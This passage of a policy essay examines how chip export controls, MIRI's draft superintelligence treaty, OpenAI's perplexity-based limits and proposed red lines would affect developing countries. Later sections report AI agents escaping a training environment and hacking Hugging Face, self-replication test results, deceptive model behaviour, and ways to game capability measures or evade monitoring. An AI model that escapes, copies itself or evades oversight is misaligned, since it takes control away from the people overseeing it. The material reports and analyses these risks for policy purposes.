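The ceiling would have affected middle-tier countries very differently. India's national AI programme had assembled about 38,000 processors by early 2026. Not all were the most advanced kind, but a country with such plans could foresee reaching the ceiling. Cassava Technologies, an African data centre company, announced plans in 2025 for about 12,000 Nvidia processors in five countries, far fewer than the rule would have allowed those countries in total. Money and electricity were tighter limits for most African buyers.

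The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. One of its reasons was the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. Officials in Washington had therefore heard the complaint about rank, though some of those countries were wealthy allies, and chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule.

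The withdrawal ended the national ceilings, so India, Brazil and Kenya could again buy advanced chips without a general limit. The older licensing system stayed in place, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for a company in each country. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of somewhat older chips to China case by case. The other embargoed countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, gained nothing.

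Buying Chinese chips instead also carried a risk. When the Commerce Department withdrew the rule, it warned companies around the world that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could break American export law. A government could therefore need Washington's permission to buy American chips and still worry about how Washington would react if it bought Chinese ones.

Cai and Guan count these controls among the ways the United States governs AI in practice, along with its cloud companies and safety standards. They say the first barrier developing countries face is infrastructure, ahead of law. They cite figures putting private investment in AI in 2025 at 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China. Even a country free to buy every chip it wanted would have trouble keeping up. Many governments will try to build their own AI anyway. Danish cites an estimate that countries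 will spend about 1.3 trillion dollars by 2030 on domestic data centres, locally trained models and independent supply chains. Those plans give middle-income countries more reason to resent a limit on chips than they had in 2022.

### A model for selected organisations

Companies can deny access too. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but a less certain gain in its ability to find them.

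The partners Anthropic named at the launch were all American organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did not publish a full list of them, so some may have been in developing countries.

The choice had a practical basis, because banks in Nairobi and Jakarta run on software from Microsoft, Amazon and the Linux developers and receive the same repairs as everyone else. But a bank or tax office with locally written software could not use Mythos to search it for flaws, and had to rely on a foreign company's judgment about who could be trusted with the model.

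The gap did not last long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version.

For a developing country, an international cap on releasing models above some level could be worse than a cap on building them. If only release were capped, the leading companies could keep using stronger models internally, perhaps to write better software or speed up their own research, while everyone else had to make do with weaker ones. Anthropic, for example, kept full use of Mythos while others waited. A cap on building would deny the stronger models to their developers as well.

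### Votes on peaceful uses

China has taken the complaint about technology denial to the General Assembly four times since 2021, in resolutions on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The first barely passed the disarmament committee. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that 55 countries, including the United States, voted against it, and that China's representative complained of the "abuse" of export controls.

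The most recent version passed the same committee at the end of October 2026. It calls on governments to balance development with security, protect developing countries' right to use technology peacefully, and avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026).

The full Assembly adopted the resolution in early December. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, linked it to AI and a widening technological gap between North and South, and said that building a "technology iron curtain" was unpopular (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*). He described the vote in favour as high but gave no figure.

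These votes are the closest thing to a direct test of opinion on technology denial, and they show that a resolution against it can pass the Assembly. They are weaker evidence about capability caps, because China's resolution is directed against restrictions that break a government's existing obligations, and a cap that governments had accepted by treaty would itself be an obligation. Kenya, for example, could vote for the resolution and later join such a treaty without contradicting itself.

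China is also an awkward advocate for this cause because it restricts its own exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and has more to gain than almost any other country from weaker controls on chips. A country may have voted yes to please a lender or trading partner, or no to please the United States.

A vote on AI in November 2026 shows how far a great power's sponsorship can divide developing countries. Russia proposed a resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and development, and the UN General Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russian diplomats presented the text as opposing any monopoly on AI by chosen states or companies and calling for wider access for developing countries (Алешин, *Комитет Генассамблеи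 ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, 2026).

That message should have been easy to support, and Cuba, for one, said that developing countries needed a real part in creating the technology and writing its rules. But at least 50 of the Group of 77's more than 130 members did not vote yes. Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate properly in the next UN dialogue on AI. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates of existing UN bodies.

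Much of the argument was about procedure, so a government that voted no was not necessarily content with its access to AI. Governments agreed more easily on access when they were not also disputing who controlled the UN process. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI for development and a Chinese one on building AI capacity, both without a vote.

### Whether a cap would preserve the leaders' advantage

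Export controls and a universal cap differ in whom they restrict first. An export control lets an American company keep training larger models while a company in Pakistan waits for permission to buy chips. A universal cap would stop the American company from training larger models, but might not affect the Pakistani one for years. If developing countries objected only to rich countries keeping what they deny to others, a universal cap should bother them much less than the chip rule did.

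The leaders in AI could agree to a cap while they were comfortably ahead. The nuclear treaty's 1967 cut-off did roughly this for the countries that already had the bomb. A cap at today's level might leave a few American and Chinese companies with the best models, most of the chips and nearly all the customers, and forbid anyone to overtake them.

This reply is only partly right, because a cap on capabilities does not by itself stop a follower from reaching the limit. If 100,000 chips can train a model at the permitted limit in three months, 10,000 chips of the same kind could do it in 30 months. That is a long wait, but the leader would still be at the limit when it ended. Without a cap, the leader would be several generations ahead by then. A cap that applies equally to everyone would therefore tend to narrow the gap in capabilities, though the leaders would keep their customers, engineers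 and data centres.

The follower still has to get the 10,000 chips. Draft superintelligence treaties often rely on limits to computing power, which governments might enforce by tracking or restricting chips. If inspectors let existing data centres keep running but refused permission for new ones in India or Brazil, the cap would still preserve the lead. An exemption for models that companies had built before the rule began would do the same. Less obviously, a limit on training compute favours companies with better methods, because they get a more capable model from the same number of calculations.

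Who can raise the cap later also matters. If governments agreed to raise it once a developer had shown that a stronger model was safe, the companies with the most researchers and testing equipment would probably qualify first, and everyone else would be behind again. Under the Montreal Protocol, a vote to change the control schedules needs a majority of rich countries and a majority of poor ones, so neither group can change them alone. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can block any amendment.

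A cap could copy the better parts of the Montreal Protocol by binding the leading countries first, giving others room to reach the limit, sharing votes on later changes, and funding access below the limit. Some proposals from 2026 promise shared computing power. India would still be the hardest government to persuade, because it hopes to build advanced models itself and has been told before that a restriction was only temporary or only about security. For a country such as Zambia, which could not be sure of having the money to take part in a UN meeting, the offer of usable computing power may matter more than the level of a cap it has no prospect of reaching.

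## Proposals to ban superintelligence

The effect of a capability cap on a developing country depends largely on how high governments set it. Proposals since late 2025 range from a one-sentence petition with no numerical limit to a long draft treaty with limits low enough to cover a university laboratory. OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal in November 2026.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

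The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

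The signatories do not agree on how strict the proposed prohibition is. Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin's (2026) announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had wanted in 2023. Both readings are possible because the strictness depends on how hard the two conditions are to meet. The prohibition would work like a safety standard if scientists agreed on a safe method within three years, but would amount to a ban if they were still arguing in 2060.

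The Statement doesn't explain who would judge whether scientists agree, or whose public has to approve. The second question matters a lot to developing countries because most of the world's people live in them, and Indians alone outnumber Americans by about four to one. A worldwide test of public support would give these countries a large say, but they would have none if only the public of the country with the laboratory counted.

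The Statement's wording would not take AI tools away from clinics or banks. The campaign's organisers say they want controllable AI for health, energy and education. Any harm to poorer countries would come from how governments enforced the prohibition, which the Statement does not specify.

### The draft treaty

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a detailed answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has fifteen articles with commentary. In a shorter conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. They also admit that governments still lack the political will for such a treaty and describe its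 numbers as best guesses.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that in advance, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the draft would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders could add further conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

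#### Limits on training

The main limits apply to the number of computing operations that developers use to train a model:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must hand over their code and data for review and use only approved methods. They also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, although officials may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.
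- Further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect is illegal above 10^23.

The top limit is far below the amount of computing developers now use. By 2025 they had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

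#### Chips and inspections

Governments would enforce the limits mainly by controlling hardware. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities declared to a new international body. Private owners would still own their chips, but a small owner might have to send them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

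The international body would track new chips from the factory onwards. That is feasible because the industry depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them.

Inspectors at the data centres could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of declared work to check that the results matched. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A member would also have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

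#### What members would gain and lose

The United States and China would run the system through a council on which each had a veto. They could invite other countries to its discussions and might later admit some as members. Until then, only the two powers could approve inspections, amend the treaty and appoint the head of the technical body. Even the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members without nuclear weapons vote on amendments.

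Countries that join would get three practical benefits under the draft. They could keep buying AI chips from other members, and these purchases would normally be approved. They could keep running existing AI models under supervision. The council's members would pay for the international body. The draft includes no fund for poorer countries, no duty to transfer technology and no guaranteed supply of computing power. The preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, but no article requires anyone to provide it.

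The penalties for staying out are much clearer. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and would need permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Taken literally, this rule covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so a Kenyan importer's handset purchases might depend on permission from an American–Chinese body. According to the commentary, members could also block outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A country that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, sabotage by hackers and, as a last resort, military attack.

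Most governments would probably join on those terms, as Scher and colleagues expect, but mainly because refusing would have such serious consequences. Their signatures would be little evidence that they liked the treaty. The draft does avoid one common complaint about the nuclear treaty, since it would not let the leading powers keep building what it forbids to others. American and Chinese companies would have to stop first, because they train the largest models.

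### How cheaply a developer could reach the limits

Defenders of a cap often say it would bind only a handful of rich companies. A short calculation can test that claim for this draft.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If 40 percent of that capacity does useful work, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 694,000 hours, to perform 10^24 operations. A developer with 1,000 chips would need about 29 days.

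Rental prices differ between suppliers and change often. Cloud companies charged very roughly 2 to 4 dollars an hour for an H100 in 2025, and the table uses 3 dollars.

| Operations | What the draft would do | Chip-hours | One way to do it | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Require approval above this level | 6,900 | 16 chips for 18 days | 21,000 dollars |
| 10^23 | Ban further training of existing models above this level | 69,000 | 100 chips for 29 days | 210,000 dollars |
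| 10^24 | Ban all training above this level | 694,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days | 2.1 million dollars |
| 10^26 | Ban it, as a run 100 times over the limit | 69 million | 100,000 chips for 29 days | 210 million dollars |

The draft's own estimate is even lower because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. Under those assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, and a run of 10^24 would cost less than a million dollars. Salaries, data and failed experiments can add several times the price of the final run, but a medium-sized company or a ministry could still afford the total. India's national AI programme has about 38,000 processors and could pass the limit in less than a day if all of them matched the H100 and worked together.

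#### Comparison with models from developing countries

Models can be compared with these limits using a common rule of thumb: training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a piece of a word) the model processes. Falcon 180B, which a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The estimates for the South African and Indian models below use the same rule, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1 comes from Scher and colleagues.

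| Model | Developer's country | Approximate operations | How the draft would treat a new model of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | South Africa | Less than 10^20 | No permission needed |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 7 × 10^23 | American and Chinese approval |
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4 × 10^24 | Banned |

The Emirates and China are not typical developing countries, but the largest model from Sarvam, an Indian start-up that builds models for Indian languages, comes close to the banned level. (The estimate for Sarvam's model counts only the parameters used for each token, about a tenth of the total.) InkubaLM, a small model for African languages, is at least a hundred times below the level at which inspectors would take an interest.

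The limit on further training of existing models may matter more than the main ban. Training a good model from scratch is expensive, so developers in poorer countries often start from a free one and train it on local languages. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, started from a Llama model made by the American company Meta. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 300 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese would take about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, just over the limit of 10^23. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion extra tokens would take just under 10^22, so small projects would not be affected. Larger projects could legally use almost 10^24 operations to train a new model, but only a tenth as many to improve a better one that already exists.

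The draft includes this rule because no treaty can recall the weights of the many powerful models that developers have already released, while inspectors can prevent anyone from making those models much stronger. But the rule would restrict the kind of adaptation that developing countries ask for.

#### What the numbers mean for the claim about rich companies

The claim is false for this draft. Companies in São Paulo, Bangalore or Jakarta could afford to exceed the main limit, and a university department could reach the threshold for needing approval from two foreign powers. The claim is much closer to the truth for a cap at 10^26 operations, because renting the computing power to reach it would alone cost around 210 million dollars. Governments should therefore ask where a cap would be set before deciding whether to support it.

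MIRI did not propose a higher cap because it would leave less room for error. If the danger begins at 10^25 operations, a cap at 10^26 would not prevent it, no matter how many governments supported the cap. A lower, more cautious cap would restrict more developing countries.

Under a ban on superintelligence, a hospital in Malawi could keep using an existing foreign model, so the burden would fall mainly on middle-income countries that want their own AI industry.

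Those countries would also have a strong complaint about existing models. Under the draft, the owner of a service such as ChatGPT could keep running models trained with far more than 10^24 operations, while a newcomer in India could never train an equivalent. This would preserve at least the leaders' commercial advantage. According to the commentary, this was acceptable in 2025 because that year's models did not seem able to do much to help build superintelligence, but stronger models would need controls on their use as well as their training. A treaty written today would probably have to restrict the leading models too, which would be fairer to newcomers but would take useful tools away from everyone.

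### OpenAI's proposal to limit models by how well they predict text

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different way to measure a cap. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose, for example, that a model reads "The capital of Peru is" and gives the word "Lima" a probability of one half. If it did equally well on every word, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 a score of about 0.99 and its latest models scores below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity can't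 be lower than 1, so these figures are presumably losses. Over that numerically small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new results in mathematics.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They also said OpenAI had paused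 work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Under the proposal, each limit would cap AI capabilities until a developer met the conditions for passing it, so the ban would not be permanent. The proposal does not include a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

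#### Jared Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. His larger aim is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he doubts that loss alone is a good enough measure for this.

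His main objection is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, and it can become much more capable with no change in the original loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

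Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A developer could change the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be badly wrong whenever a Z appeared in the test, so its score would suffer, but it could still write software or plan a cyberattack. They still consider a perplexity limit worth having as one part of a larger system, though weaker than other ways to slow development.

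The most serious objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has found evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of AI development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual scores.

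MIRI's limits avoid part of this problem because they count the operations in every stage of training. But computing power has also become a less reliable indicator of a model's ability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage used 90 to 99 percent of all training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also gain a lot from methods such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers. A company in Vietnam could use distillation to build a good model with far less computation than a limit allows, if the stronger model's owner permitted it.

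#### What OpenAI's idea would mean for developing countries

A limit near the best current scores would restrict only the few companies that can reach them, so the claim about rich companies applies much better to this proposal than to MIRI's. Latin American and African developers could keep training and adapting models and catching up. They would not have to admit foreign inspectors and could buy as many chips as before.

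Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the agreement they describe is between companies, so governments of developing countries would have no part in setting the limits. The agreement also offers no computing power or money to anyone else. A health ministry in Ghana might reasonably accept these terms, because it would give up only models that do not exist yet, but a foreign ministry that has spent years asking for a part in writing the rules might not accept them.

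### Future risks and present harms

Writers who care about developing countries disagree over whether superintelligence should be a priority for those countries. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that it should. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a group of African researchers on AI safety. The paper uses "highly capable AI" to mean systems that perform economically valuable work at least as well as people do, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

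Abungu and colleagues argue that such systems would do the most damage where institutions are weak and economies depend on cheap labour. They describe six dangers:

- loss of the jobs and exports that depend on low wages
- more destructive armed conflict
- dictatorships that last longer because AI helps them control people
- manipulation on a scale that nobody has experienced before
- further domination of local cultures by foreign ones
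- loss of control over AI, with many deaths or even human extinction

The economic argument is the most specific. Companies in rich countries have moved telephone sales and computer support to poorer countries, where wages are lower. If AI does the work for less, these companies can automate it at home. Capable robots could later let them do the same with factory work. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they would also own most of the AI and could tax the profits. A country that had depended on selling labour would have much less other income.

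The authors use Myanmar to show how quickly a foreign technology can change a poor country. Less than 1 percent of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44 percent had it by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used platforms built by companies thousands of miles away to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence.

Most of these dangers do not require AI to go out of control. A system that answers customers perfectly could ruin a call-centre industry. Bans on particular uses would help with weapons or surveillance but not with lost wages, since no government is likely to ban AI from answering telephones. That gives developing countries a reason to care about capability itself, but less clearly a reason to support a cap, because the same ability that replaces a call-centre worker could help a nurse in a village without a doctor.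 In their summary, Abungu and colleagues ask everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever influence they have over how companies develop such systems, but they do not call for a cap.

#### The case for putting present harms first

Critics reply that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI companies are already harming. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who grew up in Ethiopia, made this argument with three co-authors in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest models. They wanted governments to focus instead on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of the companies building AI.

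They had recent examples. Two months earlier, Time magazine had reported that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to avoid such material. Labour law might have raised their pay or given them counselling, but a ban on superintelligence would not have.

Another version of the argument is about access, the Group of 77's main concern in Geneva. On this view, the largest AI risk for a country such as Niger may be that its farmers and nurses never get to use AI. A strict cap would increase that risk if it made chips scarcer, and it would revive the old complaint of technology denial.

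Staff time is a large part of the problem. If a ministry has four people who understand AI and two of them spend a year on a superintelligence treaty, those two are not checking whether an imported diagnostic tool works on local patients. Abungu and colleagues accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these governments' attention, but argue that AI could make all of these problems worse.

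#### Where the two views really conflict

The two sides would support many of the same rules. Both have reasons to want limits on autonomous weapons and manipulation, and both distrust the few companies that hold so much power. They disagree when a rule against future danger creates burdens today, such as a 16-chip limit that requires a university to move its computers to a monitored site.

The dispute is partly about timing. In 2024 Abungu and colleagues expected AI to outperform people at many kinds of economically useful work within five to ten years. Two years later, OpenAI's models were already hacking at an expert level and producing new results in mathematics. These advances make it harder to dismiss the danger as a problem for another generation, but they give little indication of how soon AI will reach call centres in Manila or clinics in Niamey.

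The other part is about influence. A government that can't change what laboratories in California do may be right to assign its few experts to problems at home. But poorer countries can pool their votes and markets, and India has shown that a country with a large market can make a foreign AI company change its product within days. Countries with little influence of their own have the most need to act together, and a joint position on superintelligence would take far fewer staff than a national programme. For most small countries, it seems a fair compromise to leave the technical work to a regional body or a group such as the African Union and keep their own experts on AI that people already use.

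#### Evidence of what governments think

The best-known signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are individuals. Mary Robinson, for instance, is a former president of Ireland and cannot commit its government. MIRI's draft is still a proposal from researchers, and OpenAI's is addressed to companies, so none of these texts has required a developing country to take a position.

Governments have responded differently to related questions. The Group of 77 took no side on capability caps in Geneva. India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint", which would be hard to reconcile with needing foreign approval for a $21,000 training run. But that principle guides domestic policy and is not a position on superintelligence. India could object strongly to MIRI's limits and still accept a cap high enough not to affect its own developers.

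## Self-replicating AI and the Global Call for AI Red Lines

A government that dislikes limits on computing power could still accept a rule about how AI systems behave. The best-known proposal would forbid AI systems from copying or substantially improving themselves without explicit human approval. No development ministry wants software that spreads without permission, so a country such as Ghana or Peru would seem to give up almost nothing by accepting the ban on self-copying. It could give up more by accepting the limit on self-improvement, because AI already helps engineers build the next generation of models.

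### From the Beijing statement to a halt on self-improvement

An AI model is a set of large files and a program that runs them. To replicate, a system has to copy the files to another computer and run them there. Cloud companies routinely start extra copies when more customers log in. The danger would come from a system that copied itself without human instruction, because switching off the original would not stop the copies.

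Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed a ban on self-replicating AI in Beijing in March 2024, at one of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and assist. The other four red lines covered seeking power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators. All five limit AI systems themselves, so the list contained nothing on surveillance or other uses by governments.

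By September 2026 campaigners were asking for more. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) said every country should halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. Aguirre also wanted companies to need licences before developing or releasing a system, criminal liability for executives, and the exclusion of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Four days later, in response to a joint statement by national leaders, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, made the milder request that companies be pressed to "limit the use" of recursive self-improvement.

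| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would make it legal |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | A system able to copy or improve itself, or to create one at least as capable | Human approval and assistance |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, campaign site in 2026 | Developing or deploying a system capable of replicating or significantly improving itself | Explicit human authorisation |
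| Future of Life Institute, September 2026 | Developing recursive self-improvement | No exception stated |

All three are partly capability caps, because they forbid an ability as well as an act. Whether a rule forbids the ability or only the act matters if ordinary models already have the ability.

### What the tests found

Many AI systems can probably replicate themselves, at least in a simple form. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves without human help. One of the models was small enough to run on a personal computer. However, copying files on a machine where the system already has permission is fairly easy, and surviving on the open internet would be much harder.

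In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested separately whether models could get money and computing power, obtain their own files, start a copy elsewhere and keep it running. None of the five models posed a credible threat of spreading by itself. The best one succeeded at many of the tasks, but models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. In December the institute reported that success rates on its tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try spontaneously.

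In 2026 there were accidents as well as tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, showing that they could break into an outside company's computers, one of the skills a self-replicating system would need. Such a system would also have to copy a model and keep the copy running, so the incident makes the danger more plausible but doesn't show that any system can do all of this.

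A law banning every model that can copy itself under easy conditions would have covered several freely available models by early 2025. Those models would be legal under a law that banned only unauthorised copying, as long as their operators kept them under control.

### What a ban would cost a developing country

A ban on unauthorised copying would barely restrict ordinary uses of AI. Suppose a hospital group in Nairobi runs a chatbot that gets busy at eight every morning. Its cloud provider starts more copies automatically, under a rule that a person approved months earlier. Approving the rule should count as approving the copies. The Beijing wording also requires human "assistance". Read very strictly, that would mean an engineer had to help make every copy, but the scientists are very unlikely to have meant that.

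A ban on the ability to self-replicate could cut companies in Lagos or Hanoi off from the open models they adapt, if regulators decided that those models had this ability. Countries that want open models therefore have a good reason to ask for a ban on the act of self-replication instead.

The enforcement plan in the Beijing statement also has a drawback for developing countries. The scientists wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of whether a country's laws met common standards. Laos, for example, might have to write a law and pass an audit about a kind of AI that nobody there builds. The scientists also asked for international institutions to share AI's benefits broadly, but the statement doesn't specify any money or computing power for poorer countries.

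#### AI that helps with AI research

The line between using AI in research and letting it improve itself is hard to draw. At one end, an engineer asks an AI assistant to fix an error in training code. Somewhere in the middle, a model writes thousands of Swahili sentences to train a smaller model. At the far end, AI agents design, train and test their own successor while people look at a summary.

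A rule against all of this would hurt small teams badly, because a start-up with ten engineers may depend on an AI assistant more than a laboratory with a thousand. The Beijing statement avoids some of that harm by covering only new systems at least as capable as the one that creates them. A Nigerian company could still use a leading American model to build a small Yoruba one, but an American laboratory could not let its best model build a better one unless people approved and helped.

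A ban on AI-assisted research would still affect the laboratory's customers. Suppose an AI consultation at a rural clinic costs 90 cents, and research cuts the price by two-thirds each year. After two years it would cost 10 cents. If a ban halved the pace of these cuts, it would cost 30 cents, and a ministry paying for 20 million consultations a year would spend 4 million dollars more. Nobody knows how much a ban would slow research, and the clinic could keep using its existing models, but delay is the main drawback for countries that build no leading models.

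A strong argument on the other side is that automated research would probably help the companies with the most chips and the best models most, and could put them permanently ahead. India has more to fear from that than the United States does. A ban might therefore help followers catch up, even though India's own developers would have to obey it.

Both sides might accept a rule that allowed AI-assisted research but required people to review each new model. The review would be the rule's weak point, because an engineer could click "approve" on 500 changes a day and understand very few of them. Inspectors would have to look inside companies to find out whether anyone was really checking. Most developing countries have no leading AI company to inspect, so they would depend on American and Chinese regulators for those inspections.

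### The Global Call and its examples

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that grouped a ban on self-replicating AI with much more familiar prohibitions. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines acknowledges AI's potential to improve human wellbeing, but warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It adds that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, yet companies are giving them more freedom to act. The signatories therefore urge governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with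 strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The agreement would build on existing rules and companies' voluntary promises, and hold all advanced AI providers to the same limits.

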